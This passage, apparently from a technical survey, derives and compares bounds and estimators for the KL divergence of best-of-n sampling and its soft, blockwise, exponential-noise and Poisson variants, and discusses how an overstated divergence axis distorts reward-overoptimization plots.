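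R(s) = log[ n(1−s)/(1−sⁿ) ] − (n−1)·sⁿ·log s/(1−sⁿ) − (n−1)/n.

The proof has three steps.

1. R falls as s rises. Writing s = e^(−2u), the derivative of R has the same sign as n(n−1)·u·sinh u − sinh(nu)·sinh((n−1)u). This is never positive, because sinh(nu) ≥ n·sinh u and sinh((n−1)u) ≥ (n−1)·u.
2. A response with probability ε has s = 1 − ε/b. Since b is at most 1, s is at most 1 − ε, so its remaining divergence is at least R(1−ε). Of all positions in the ranking, the top leaves the least.
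3. The estimator subtracts (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)·R(1−ε) from K_n. The factor in front is at most 1, so d_n subtracts no more than the response's true remaining divergence.

Averaged over returned responses, d_n therefore subtracts no more than the gap, so its average is at least D_n. Dropping the factor in the third step would still give an upper bound, but it would lower the estimate by at most about 0.02 nats.

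The same steps work when rewards tie and best-of-n breaks ties at random. The interval then covers a whole reward level, and since the level is at least as probable as the response, its ratio s is even smaller. The average of d_n still exceeds the true divergence, but it can do so by a large margin.

### How many repetitions

The estimate from a single run can be far from the true divergence, even when the estimator is almost exactly right on average. In the earlier five-response model, the best response has probability 0.0001 and the other four have almost 0.25 each. At n = 1,000, best-of-n returns the second-best response 90% of the time, which gives d_n = 1.39 nats. In nearly all other cases it returns the best response, which gives 5.91 nats. The average is 1.817 nats, which matches the true divergence to three decimal places. With ten runs, there is a 37% chance that none finds the best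 response, and the estimate is then 1.39 nats.

One must also average the values of d_n, not the probabilities. Inserting the average ε of this model into d_n gives 1.49 nats.

Beirami and colleagues show this spread by plotting two exponentially weighted averages of the estimator, one favouring low values and the other high. The two averages differ widely where a run may or may not find a particular response. To limit the error, they recommend averaging over a number of runs of order log n · log(1/δ), which they say guarantees a standard deviation below δ.

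That number is too small. Averaging M independent runs divides the standard deviation by √M, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs. The recommended number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so multiplying it by a constant would not fix the problem.

The correct worst case follows from the range of the estimator. A quantity between 0 and K_n has a standard deviation of at most K_n/2, so a standard error of δ requires at most

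M = (K_n/(2δ))²

runs. For n = 64 and δ = 0.1 this is 252 runs, or about 16,000 responses to a single prompt. For δ = 0.01 it is about 25,000 runs. The recommendation, with its constant set to 1, would give about 10 and 19.

Most prompts need fewer runs than the worst case. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, use a sharper inequality for a related estimator: if a quantity lies between 0 and C and averages m, its variance is at most m(C − m). For d_n at n = 64 with an average of 0.3 nats, this reduces the worst case for a standard error of 0.1 from 252 runs to 87. If every returned response is rare, d_n equals K_n each time and one run is enough. In the five-response model at n = 1,000, the standard deviation of d_n is about 1.33 nats, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 176 runs, compared with a worst case of 873.

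There are two ways to save samples. The first is to reuse them, as *WebGPT* does to estimate average reward. One calculates d_n for each response in a pool of N and averages the values with the weights from *WebGPT*'s estimator. This gives the average of d_n over all possible best-of-n runs within the pool, and its variance is no higher than that of splitting the pool into N/n separate runs.

The second is to average over prompts, which most experiments do anyway. With one best-of-64 run on each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average divergence is at most 3.17/(2√1,000) ≈ 0.05 nats. A study that reports only this average needs no repetitions, but they matter for estimating the divergence for a particular prompt.

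### Where d_n fails

Because d_n uses the probability of a single response, it doesn't account for ties between different responses. Suppose a checker passes 30% of a model's long answers, and every answer has negligible probability. The pass/fail formula gives the true divergence of best-of-16 as 1.179 nats. But ε is close to zero for every returned answer, so d_16 is 1.835, the same value the log n formula gives. More runs don't help, since each returns the same value.

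If best-of-n breaks ties at random, setting ε to the probability of the returned reward level fixes this. For a passing answer, ε is 0.3 and d_16 is 1.185 nats. In the 0.3% of runs that return a failing answer, ε is 0.7 and d_16 is 0.36 nats. The average over all runs is 1.182 nats, which is within 0.004 nats of the true divergence.

The model can't supply a level's probability, though, because it gives only the probability of the answer it wrote, not the total probability of all the answers that would have passed. Estimating how common a level is requires scoring many responses, and the rewards from those responses are then enough without the model's probabilities.

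### Estimating reward levels from a pool

With rewards but no probabilities, one can draw a pool of N responses, count how many fall into each reward level, and put the observed shares into the exact formula. Let p̂_ℓ be the share of the pool in level ℓ, F̂_ℓ the share with a reward no higher, and F̂⁻_ℓ the share with a lower one. The estimate is

Σ_ℓ (F̂_ℓⁿ − F̂⁻_ℓⁿ)·log[ (F̂_ℓⁿ − F̂⁻_ℓⁿ)/p̂_ℓ ].

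The method needs N responses and N reward evaluations per prompt, and the same responses can be reused for every n well below N. A deterministic scorer gives identical responses identical rewards, so the method also handles prompts with few likely responses. It works with closed models that don't report token probabilities.

If no two rewards in the pool tie, each draw forms its own level, and the estimate equals the divergence for N equally likely responses, which is slightly below K_n. The difference is about 0.00001 nats for n = 16 and N = 1,000, and only about 0.04 nats even when N = n.

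With ties, the estimate can be too low or too high on average. For the pass/fail checker with p = 0.3 and n = 16, estimates from a pool of 16 responses average 1.15 nats, while the true value is 1.18. With p = 0.6 and the same pool size, they average 0.53, while the true value is 0.51. The estimate is a curved function of the observed pass rate, so random errors in that rate lower the average where the function bends downwards and raise it where the function bends upwards.

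No adjustment can remove this bias entirely, because the average of any estimate from a fixed number of draws is a polynomial in p, and D_n contains logarithms of p and 1 − p, which no polynomial matches exactly. For pools of reasonable size, random error is a bigger problem than the bias. At p = 0.3 and n = 16, the standard error is about 0.16 nats with a pool of 64 and 0.04 nats with a pool of 1,000.

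The divergence is harder to estimate when some levels are rare. Suppose only 1% of answers pass. The true divergence at n = 16 is then 0.27 nats, but 37% of pools of 100 contain no passing answer and give an estimate of zero. Pools with two or three passing answers give estimates that are too high, which largely offsets the zeros and brings the average over many pools to 0.25. An average over many prompts is therefore fairly reliable, but a zero from one pool is weak evidence that selection changes nothing.

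For a pass/fail reward, an unbiased estimate does exist for the ceiling log(1/p). As in the example from OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, one draws responses until one passes. If the first pass comes on draw M, Beirami and colleagues use the harmonic number

H_{M−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1)

as the estimate, with H_0 = 0. A first draw that passes gives 0, and a first pass on the fourth draw gives 1.83.

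The estimate is right on average because the term 1/i appears in the sum only if the first i draws all fail, which has probability (1−p)^i. The average is therefore the sum of (1−p)^i/i over all i, which is the series for log(1/p). The variance is below π²/6 ≈ 1.64 for every p, so 165 repetitions are enough for a standard error of at most 0.1 nats. At p = 0.3, about 89 repetitions are enough, which takes roughly 300 draws in total. The method works only if the model can solve the problem, since otherwise the sampling never stops.

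### Counting ties at the top

The candidates that best-of-n has already drawn contain a rougher estimate. Let T be the number of candidates that share the highest reward. If best-of-n picks one of them at random, then

D_n ≤ E[ log(n/T) ].

To prove this, compare best-of-n with a procedure that draws the same pool of n candidates and returns one of them uniformly at random.

1. Both procedures produce a pool and the position of the chosen candidate. The pools have the same distribution, so only the choice of position contributes to the divergence between the two procedures.
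2. For a given pool, best-of-n chooses each of the T top candidates with probability 1/T, and the random pick chooses each with probability 1/n. The log ratio is log(n/T), so the divergence is E[log(n/T)].
3. Keep only the chosen response and discard the rest. Best-of-n then leaves a draw from π^(n). The random pick leaves a draw from π_ref, because a randomly chosen member of an independent sample is an ordinary sample. By the data processing inequality, discarding information cannot increase the divergence, so D_n is at most E[log(n/T)].

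Phan and colleagues use this argument for soft best-of-n, where every candidate has a positive chance of selection. Their estimator is log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. If T candidates have equal probability and the rest have zero, the estimator equals log(n/T). Their theorem assumes positive weights, but the argument works without that assumption because best-of-n never chooses a candidate that the random pick could not.

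For the checker with p = 0.3 and n = 16, the average of log(16/T) is 1.28 nats, which is 0.10 above the true divergence and 0.56 below the formula's value. A run in which five of the 16 candidates pass contributes log(16/5) = 1.16, and a run in which all 16 fail contributes 0 because they all tie. At n = 64 the average is 1.22 and the true divergence is 1.20, so the estimate improves as more candidates tie.

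The method needs no extra samples and no knowledge of the reward scale, but without ties it gives log n, which is nearly 1 nat above K_n. It improves on the formula only if the average of log T is above (n−1)/n, which for large n means a typical T of about 2.7 or more. On a hard problem where 1% of answers pass, best-of-16 usually has at most one passing candidate. The average of log(16/T) is 0.40 nats, which is about 50% above the true divergence of 0.27 but far below the formula's 1.84.

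The next table compares the estimates for three kinds of prompt with n = 16. All values are averages in nats.

| Estimate | Long free text, continuous reward | Ten equally likely answers, distinct rewards | Long answers, pass/fail with p = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True divergence | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.18 |
| Formula K_16 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Simple bound | 2.77 | 2.10 | 2.77 |
| d_16, response's own probability | 1.84 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
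| d_16, level's probability | 1.84 | 1.76 | 1.18 |
| Average of log(16/T) | 2.77 | 2.21 | 1.28 |

With ten equally likely answers, the tie count does worse than the formula because the best answer appears only once or twice in most runs, and the response's probability identifies a common answer much better than two or three repeats do. With the checker, the tie count does better. Both d_n and the tie count are upper bounds on average, so someone with both probabilities and rewards can average each over many runs and use the smaller average. Taking the smaller value in each run and averaging those is not guaranteed to give an upper bound.

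The tie count usually needs few repetitions. Phan and colleagues tested their estimator on made-up distributions with 1,000 outcomes and found that the average over 16 pools was a reliable upper bound and the average over 64 was very close to the expected value. Those tests used weighted selection, but the checker example behaves similarly. With p = 0.3 and n = 16, the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of 0.44 nats, so the standard error is 0.11 with 16 runs and 0.06 with 64.

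The bound can fail if the software breaks ties by content, for example by returning the shortest of the tied candidates. In that example, T should count only the candidates still tied after the length comparison.

If the judge is noisy, both methods that use only rewards estimate the divergence between the distributions of scores, not responses. In the earlier example of an unreliable judge, the divergence was 0.96 nats for the scores and 0.23 for the responses. Detecting this difference from the pool or the tie count requires scoring the same responses again.

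### Tests on Gemma 2 9B

Beirami and colleagues tried d_n on real text with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and chose four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training chat models:

- turning "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question
- describing the function of a computer motherboard
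- naming the capital of France
- giving three tips for staying healthy

One set of tests used the response's log-likelihood under the reference policy as the reward, so best-of-n returned the most probable candidate. The other set used minus the response's length, so best-of-n returned the shortest candidate.

They compared the average of d_n with the log n formula and with d_n(p*), the bound from their theorem. They estimated p* from the best of 100 samples. With the log-likelihood reward, two of the four prompts, including the question about France, had a best response that was sampled often. For these two, d_n was well below the formula and very close to d_n(p*). The formula was already loose at about n = 20, where it gives 2.05 nats. The length reward gave similar results.

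An appendix repeats the tests with four translation prompts. Two ask for "I want to buy bread" in German and in French, and the other two ask for translations of the paper's abstract. The two pairs differ mainly in length, and therefore in how many likely translations they have.

The tests show that the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence for a real model and an ordinary question, at commonly used values of n. They don't show how often this happens. Beirami and colleagues describe the four Alpaca examples as cherry-picked, and eight prompts are too few to represent a dataset.

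The log-likelihood reward also makes a large gap more likely, because it ranks the model's most probable response first, which makes p* as high as it can be for that prompt. A trained reward model might score a rarer answer highest, and the gap could then almost disappear, as in the example with the stock refusal. The choice of reward hardly matters for the capital of France, because the answer has so few phrasings, but it could determine the size of the gap for a prompt with one stock answer and many long alternatives.

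The length reward also produces ties between responses of equal length, so d_n computed from the response's own probability is too high. In an extreme case where a prompt had ten equally likely answers, all of the same length, selection by length would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero, but d_16 would be 1.76 nats.

Using 100 samples to estimate p* is also safer with the log-likelihood reward than with the length reward. With the log-likelihood reward, the true best response is at least as probable as the best of the 100 samples. Since d_n falls as ε rises, using the sample's probability can only raise the bound, so it stays valid. With the length reward, the shortest possible response may be far less probable than the shortest of the 100, so the calculated curve is an estimate and not a guaranteed bound.

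The captions of these plots also list an exact divergence, but the paper doesn't explain how to calculate one for real text. The clear evidence that d_n is accurate comes from small artificial models, where the exact divergence is available. Beirami and colleagues plot both for uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 responses and for the two staircase examples, and the average of d_n follows the exact divergence closely in every case.

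## Bounding soft, blockwise and randomized variants

The only setting in best-of-n is the whole number n, and raising it from 1 to 2 already allows a divergence of up to 0.19 nats. Several variants offer finer control or need fewer samples. They choose among the candidates at random, select a few tokens at a time, add noise to the rewards, or draw a random number of candidates. Each variant samples from a different distribution, so it needs its own bound.

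### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and returns response i with probability

w_i = exp(β·r_i) / Σ_j exp(β·r_j).

At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, so the result is an ordinary sample. As β grows, the procedure approaches best-of-n. If β stays fixed and n grows, it approaches the policy that has the highest average reward of any policy with the same divergence. That policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(β·r). Nobody can sample text directly from it, because its normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses. Unlike best-of-n, soft best-of-n depends on the size of the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

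K_n is still an upper bound on the divergence for every β. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) shows that choosing with the weights w_i is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each β·r_i and returning the response with the highest total. Soft best-of-n is therefore best-of-n with independent scorer noise, and the K_n bound holds in that case. But K_n doesn't depend on β, while the true divergence is zero at β = 0, so the bound is far too high when selection is weak.

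*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a bound that does depend on β, for rewards between 0 and R_max:

D ≤ log[ n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−βR_max)) ].

A candidate's weight is highest when its own reward is R_max and all the others are 0, which gives 1/(1 + (n−1)·e^(−βR_max)). Soft best-of-n multiplies a response's probability under the reference policy by at most n times this weight. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio, so it is at most log(n/(1 + (n−1)·e^(−βR_max))).

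At β = 0 the bound is correctly zero. As β grows, it approaches log n rather than K_n because it uses the largest ratio instead of the average. For n = 16 it exceeds K_16 once βR_max is above about 2.27, so the smaller of the two is the better bound when only n, β and the reward range are known.

### The entropy of the selection weights

The rewards of the candidates give a better bound through the estimator of Phan and colleagues, of which the earlier tie count is a special case:

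log n − H(w), where H(w) = −Σ_i w_i·log w_i,

Its average over pools is at least the divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference policy. The rewards need not be bounded, as long as the limit policy exists and has a finite divergence. If the rewards are bounded, the average is at most the bound from the reward range, because no weight can exceed the largest weight the range allows.

Phan and colleagues also compare soft best-of-n with its limit policy. Let D_β be the divergence of the limit policy from the reference policy. They prove two inequalities for every n:

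- soft best-of-n has a divergence of at most D_β
- the average of log n − H(w) is less than D_β + log 2.

For the first, let t be the factor by which the limit policy multiplies a response's probability. The corresponding factor for soft best-of-n is

h(t) = n·E[ t/(t + T) ],

where T is the sum of the limit policy's factors for the other n−1 draws. As t rises, h(t) rises too, but the ratio h(t)/t falls. Both factors average 1 under the reference policy, so neither can be larger than the other for every response. They must be equal at some value c, with h(t) above t for smaller t and below t for larger t. Drawing only n candidates therefore pulls every factor towards c without changing the average. The divergence is the average of the convex function t·log t, so this pull can't increase it.

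The proof of the second inequality compares an ordinary pool with a pool in which soft best-of-n returned the first candidate. The divergence between the two equals the average of log n − H(w). By the chain rule, it splits into a part for the other n−1 candidates and a part for the first candidate given the others. The part for the first candidate is at most D_β, by the same argument about factors. The part for the others is positive because the first candidate is more likely to win when they are weak, and Phan and colleagues show that it is at most log[2n/(n+1)]. This bound is always below log 2 ≈ 0.69, and is about 0.47 for n = 4.

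The earlier checker passes 30% of long answers. If passing answers get a reward of 1 and failing ones get 0, soft best-of-16 with β = 3 returns a passing answer 87% of the time.

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---:|
| True divergence of soft best-of-16 | 0.72 |
| Average of log n − H(w) | 0.77 |
| Limit policy, D_β | 0.78 |
| K_16 | 1.84 |
| Bound from the reward range | 2.21 |

The entropy bound is only 0.06 nats too high here, while both bounds that leave out the actual rewards are more than a nat too high.

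Phan and colleagues tested the same comparison on a fixed model with eight possible outputs, using four sets of rewards between 0 and 1 that ranged from favouring common outputs to favouring rare ones. With only eight outputs, they could calculate the exact divergence by enumerating every combination of candidates. Their estimate of the average of log n − H(w), from 50,000 pools, closely followed the exact divergence for all four sets of rewards. The divergence was small when common outputs had high rewards and much larger when rare ones did. The bound from the reward range was the same for all four sets because they share the same range. In one setting with β = 12, that bound tends to 12 nats as n grows, although the true divergence levels off well below it.

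### Estimating from below

An upper bound doesn't show how far it is above the true divergence, so Phan and colleagues add an estimator that is too low on average. For a returned response Y, it draws M fresh sets of n−1 competitors and calculates the probability that soft best-of-n would pick Y over those competitors in each set. The average of these probabilities, multiplied by n, is an unbiased estimate of how many times likelier Y is under soft best-of-n than under the reference policy. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of this estimate is too low on average. The estimator averages these logarithms over many returned responses, and it approaches the true divergence as M and the number of returned responses grow.

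On a made-up distribution with 1,000 outcomes and n = 64, the true divergence was about 1.895 nats, while the upper estimate averaged 1.969 and D_β was 1.994. For the same number of samples, the lower estimate varied much more than the upper one. It also needs extra competitors for every returned response, while the upper estimate uses only the rewards that soft best-of-n has already computed. The lower estimate is therefore more useful for an occasional check than for every experiment. In most of these tests, the best use of a fixed budget was to draw one set of competitors per response and examine more responses.

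The upper estimate can exceed D_β, but probably by much less than log 2. In one small example it averaged 0.603 nats at n = 6, while D_β was 0.559. Phan and colleagues searched for larger excesses and found at most 0.084 nats with two outcomes. They found an excess of 0.142 nats at n = 320 with a reference policy that put only 1% of its probability on the component matching the limit policy and split the rest between two distant components. A million random pairs of distributions over 256 outcomes produced nothing substantially larger. These results suggest that the best constant is near 0.15, but the only proven constant is still log 2.

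### A bound for weak selection

The first inequality also gives a simple bound that requires only β and the reward range R, the difference between the highest and lowest reward. As β rises, D_β grows at a rate of β times the variance of the reward under the limit policy. The variance of any quantity with range R is at most R²/4. Adding up this growth from zero to β gives

D ≤ D_β ≤ (βR)²/8.

For the checker with β = 3, this bound is 1.13 nats, which is below K_16 but well above the true value of 0.72. The improvement over the earlier bound, which uses the reward range, is much larger when selection is weak. With βR = 0.5 and n = 16, the earlier bound is 0.46 nats and the new one is 0.03. The new bound grows with the square of β, so it soon becomes useless for strong selection, where K_n is the better choice.

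### Selecting block by block

In blockwise best-of-n, the model generates n continuations of B tokens each, a reward function scores the partial responses, and the procedure appends the highest-scoring continuation to the response. This repeats until a selected block ends the response. If B is longer than any response, this is ordinary best-of-n.

Beirami and colleagues derive its bound from the chain rule. Under either policy, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it. The log ratio for the whole response is therefore the sum of the log ratios for its blocks. Given the text so far, choosing the next block is an ordinary best-of-n run with that text added to the prompt, so its expected log ratio is at most K_n. Adding these up until the response ends gives

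D ≤ E[ ⌈length/B⌉ ]·K_n,

where ⌈length/B⌉ is the number of blocks, rounded up. The average runs over responses from blockwise best-of-n, since the selection may favour longer or shorter responses than the reference policy writes.

Suppose every response has 200 tokens, B is 32 and n is 4. Each response then has seven blocks, and K_4 is 0.636 nats, so the bound is 4.45 nats. For whole responses, the log n formula gives the same value when n is about 233. Blockwise selection generates about 800 tokens per answer, whereas best-of-233 generates about 46,600. The difference arises because blockwise selection chooses among four candidates at each of seven steps, so it can make a response up to 4⁷ = 16,384 times as likely, compared with 233 times for best-of-233.

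Methods with equal bounds can still differ in divergence and reward. The bound holds for any way of scoring partial responses, even one unrelated to the quality of the finished answer, but the scores need to predict that quality to improve the final reward. Beirami and colleagues say that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar tradeoff between reward and divergence with n about ten times smaller.

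When responses differ in length, the bound requires rounding up the number of blocks for each response before averaging. Suppose half of the responses have 33 tokens and half have 65. With 32-token blocks, they take two and three blocks respectively, so the average is 2.5 and the bound is 1.59 nats. Dividing the average length of 49 tokens by 32 and then rounding up would give two blocks and an incorrect value of 1.27 nats.

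The bound is loosest for short blocks. With single-token blocks, the bound for the same 200-token response is 127 nats, although many tokens in ordinary text have only one or two plausible alternatives. Each block is its own best-of-n run, so the estimator d_n(ε) from Beirami and colleagues can replace K_n, where ε is the probability of the returned block given the text before it. Summing d_n over the blocks of each response and averaging over responses still gives an upper bound, by the same chain rule. With n = 4, a token with probability 0.9 under the model adds 0.10 nats instead of 0.64. As with whole responses, d_n doesn't account for ties between different blocks.

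### Adding exponential noise

ExpBoN, the method of Liu and colleagues, also draws n responses, but it adds exponential instead of Gumbel noise. It returns the response with the highest value of

r_i/λ + E_i,

where each E_i is an independent exponential variable with mean 1, and λ corresponds to 1/β. The limit policy as n grows is the same as for soft best-of-n.

With exponential noise, some of the returned responses are exact samples from the limit policy even at finite n. If r_max is the highest possible reward, a candidate with reward r has a noisy score above r_max/λ with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ), which is proportional to the factor that the limit policy applies. When at least one candidate exceeds this threshold, the returned response follows the limit policy exactly. The probability that none does falls exponentially with n. For the checker with λ = 1/3, a single draw exceeds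 the threshold 33% of the time, so all 16 draws fall short about 0.15% of the time.

ExpBoN with n = 16 therefore returns a passing answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the limit policy and 87.3% for soft best-of-16. Its divergence is 0.78 nats, compared with 0.72 for soft best-of-16. Liu and colleagues prove that ExpBoN's average reward is never lower than that of soft best-of-n for the same candidates and λ.

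Their bound on the divergence is

D ≤ min( log n, Δ²/(2λ²) ),

where Δ is the reward range. To derive it, write a = Δ/λ. Even in the most extreme cases, when a candidate has the highest reward and all others the lowest, or the reverse, ExpBoN changes its probability by a factor between e^(−a) and e^a. These factors average 1 under the reference policy. Between the two extremes, the convex function t·log t lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, and this line has the value a·tanh(a/2) at t = 1. The divergence is therefore at most a·tanh(a/2), which is at most a²/2.

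Both terms can be improved. The noise is independent for each draw, so K_n can replace log n, as for soft best-of-n. The argument that finite n pulls every factor towards a common value also works for ExpBoN. Let s = r/λ, and let G(v) be the probability that a single noisy score is at most v. ExpBoN multiplies a response's probability by

n·e^s·∫_s^∞ e^(−v)·G(v)^(n−1) dv.

This factor rises with the reward, because a higher score beats more competitors. But it rises more slowly than e^s, because the integral covers a shorter range when s is larger. These are the two properties that the argument needs, so the divergence of ExpBoN is at most D_β with β = 1/λ. The bound becomes

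D ≤ min( K_n, Δ²/(8λ²) ).

Liu and colleagues illustrate ExpBoN with three responses whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, using λ = 0.5. For n = 10, their bound is 1.29 nats and the improved bound is 0.32 nats. The limit policy is only 0.14 nats from the reference policy, so even the improved bound is more than twice the true divergence. The improved bound is loose here because it covers the worst case, in which half of the probability is at each end of the reward range, while the highest reward in this example is rare.

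### Drawing a random number of responses

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes n instead of the choice among candidates. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so there is always at least one response, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. The average number of responses is μ + 1. The strength of selection can vary continuously because μ can be any positive number.

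In the continuous case, the returned quantile is at most u only if the one guaranteed draw and all the Poisson draws are. This has probability u·e^(−μ(1−u)), so the density of the returned quantile is

(1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)).

Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the divergence:

log(μ+1) − 1 + e^(−μ−1)·[Ei(μ+1) − Ei(1)]/μ.

Here Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function in numerical libraries. With μ = 1, or two responses on average, the divergence is 0.11 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. With μ = 15 it is 1.78 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. For large μ the last term is close to 1/μ², so the divergence is approximately log(μ+1) − 1.

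Khalaf and colleagues derive the expression for rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-Poisson uses only the order of the rewards, so it also holds for any other continuous reward distribution. For text, the expression is an upper bound, by the same interval argument as for K_n. For the coin with one better side, the true divergence of Best-of-Poisson with μ = 15 is 0.69 nats, while the expression gives 1.78 nats.

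The comparison between Best-of-Poisson and the limit policy does depend on the rewards being uniform. Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that, at equal average reward, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher for any μ. Ordinary best-of-n is also close to optimal for uniform rewards. Its divergence exceeds the limit policy's by 0.02 nats at n = 2 and 0.002 at n = 16, so Best-of-Poisson improves the tradeoff mainly when n is small. Best-of-Poisson can also reach divergences between those of best-of-n at neighbouring values of n.

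### Comparing the bounds

In the table, R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and β is 1/λ for ExpBoN.

| Procedure | Bound on the divergence | What one must know | When it is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n or ExpBoN | K_n | n | Selection is weak, or many responses repeat or tie |
| Soft best-of-n | log[n/(1 + (n−1)e^(−βR))] | n, β and R | Selection is strong, or common responses already have high rewards |
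| Soft best-of-n | Average of log n − H(w) | Rewards of the candidates in several pools, and β | Selection is strong and few candidates tie (up to about 1 nat above K_n) |
| Soft best-of-n or ExpBoN | (βR)²/8 | β and R | Selection is strong, or most rewards are close together |
| ExpBoN | min(log n, (βR)²/2) | n, β and R | Always looser than the smaller of K_n and (βR)²/8 for n ≥ 2 and R > 0 |
| Blockwise best-of-n | Expected number of blocks × K_n | n, B and the lengths of returned responses | Blocks are short and have few likely continuations, or their scores tie |
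| Best-of-Poisson | log(μ+1) − 1 + e^(−μ−1)[Ei(μ+1) − Ei(1)]/μ | μ | The prompt has few likely responses, or rewards tie |

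## Plotting and bounding reward against divergence

Plots that compare methods of optimizing a language model usually show average reward against KL divergence, with one curve per method. The divergence is measured for trained policies, but best-of-n is usually plotted using K_n.

Researchers still use K_n in this way, more than two years after Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls it the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate".

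### The curves of Gao and colleagues

The best-known plots of this kind come from Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward model, which stood in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. In the main experiments, the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions.

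Gao and colleagues selected responses by proxy reward and plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For a small change in a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like a distance. With the gold reward set to zero at n = 1, the best-of-n results fitted the curve

R(d) = d·(α − β·d).

This curve rises at first with slope α, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. The peak has height α²/(4β) and lies at a divergence of α²/(4β²). The curve predicted the later results well, up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d·(α − β·log d) fitted better.

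They link the two coefficients to different kinds of proxy error. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, selection favours responses with high noise as well as good responses. When both parts are Gaussian with equal variance, half of the gain in proxy reward is noise. The gold reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy reward from the start, which lowers α. They attribute β mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

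Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from selection, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The best-of-n experiments calculated divergence as K_n, which depends only on n, so the two policies peaked at almost the same n. Their true divergences at the peak could have differed.

### How an overstated axis changes the fit

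Suppose K_n is c times the true divergence at every n, with c > 1, and the gold reward follows R(d) when d is computed from the true divergence. Plotted against K_n, the reward still follows a curve of the same form, but with α divided by √c and β divided by c. The peak has the same height but appears at c times its true divergence.

In the earlier dataset, where a tenth of the prompts always get the same answer, the true average divergence is 0.9·K_n, so c is 1.11. Fitting against K_n gives an α that is 5% too low and a β that is 10% too low, and it moves a peak at 5.4 nats to 6.0. The best n is the same on either axis, because each n keeps the same reward.

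The error is worse if the true divergence levels off while K_n keeps growing. For the coin from the proof of the upper bound, with a reward of 1 for the better side and 0 for the worse, best-of-n gains 0.44 at n = 4 and 0.50 at n = 64, and can never gain more than 0.50. A curve of the form d·(α − β·d) through these two points, with K_n as the divergence, peaks at 2.0 nats and then falls, predicting a gain of only 0.25 at n = 1,000. The true gain there is still 0.50, because the policy has stopped changing.

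In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the error should be negligible for most prompts. Their reward models output a continuous score, so ties between different long answers are rare. At n = 60,000, the gap is below 0.05 nats if no response has a probability above about 0.0000008, because G_n ≤ n·max π_ref. At the branching factor of 1.28 that Yang and colleagues measured for a newer model, a typical response is that improbable once it has about 57 tokens. Some of the instructions probably had short answers, but such instructions would have to make up a large share of the dataset to move the peak much.

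### Which method the plot favours

When a plot uses the formula for best-of-n and a measured divergence for trained policies, each best-of-n point is either in the right place or too far to the right. This can make best-of-n seem to need more divergence than it does to reach a given reward. Beirami and colleagues call the published curves "conservative" because the true best-of-n curve is at least as good as the plotted one.

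For example, this can reverse a comparison when the reward is a pass/fail check. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses pass. Best-of-4 passes 76% of the time, with a true divergence of 0.45 nats and a K_4 of 0.64. An optimal policy trained by reinforcement learning to a divergence of exactly 0.64 nats passes 84% of the time. The plot shows both methods at 0.64 nats, with the trained policy 8 percentage points better. But best-of-n is optimal for a pass/fail reward, so no trained policy could pass more than 76% of the time at a divergence of 0.45 nats.

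The same bias affects theoretical comparisons that allow the optimal policy a KL divergence of up to K_n, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar do for single-token responses. In their continuous example, best-of-n has a divergence of exactly K_n, but in their discrete example its divergence is slightly lower, so the optimal policy is allowed slightly more divergence than best-of-n uses.

This bias does not undermine results that favour best-of-n. For example, replacing K_n with the true value could only widen the difference in divergence that Gao and colleagues found between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. A wider difference would not show that best-of-n is the better method overall. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* warns that "not all nats are equal". Gao and colleagues explain that a policy change unrelated to reward still adds to the divergence, and that a small, targeted change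 can alter behaviour a great deal.

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which doesn't require a divergence. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike on this plot than when plotted against divergence. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger difference between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaks higher than best-of-n's.

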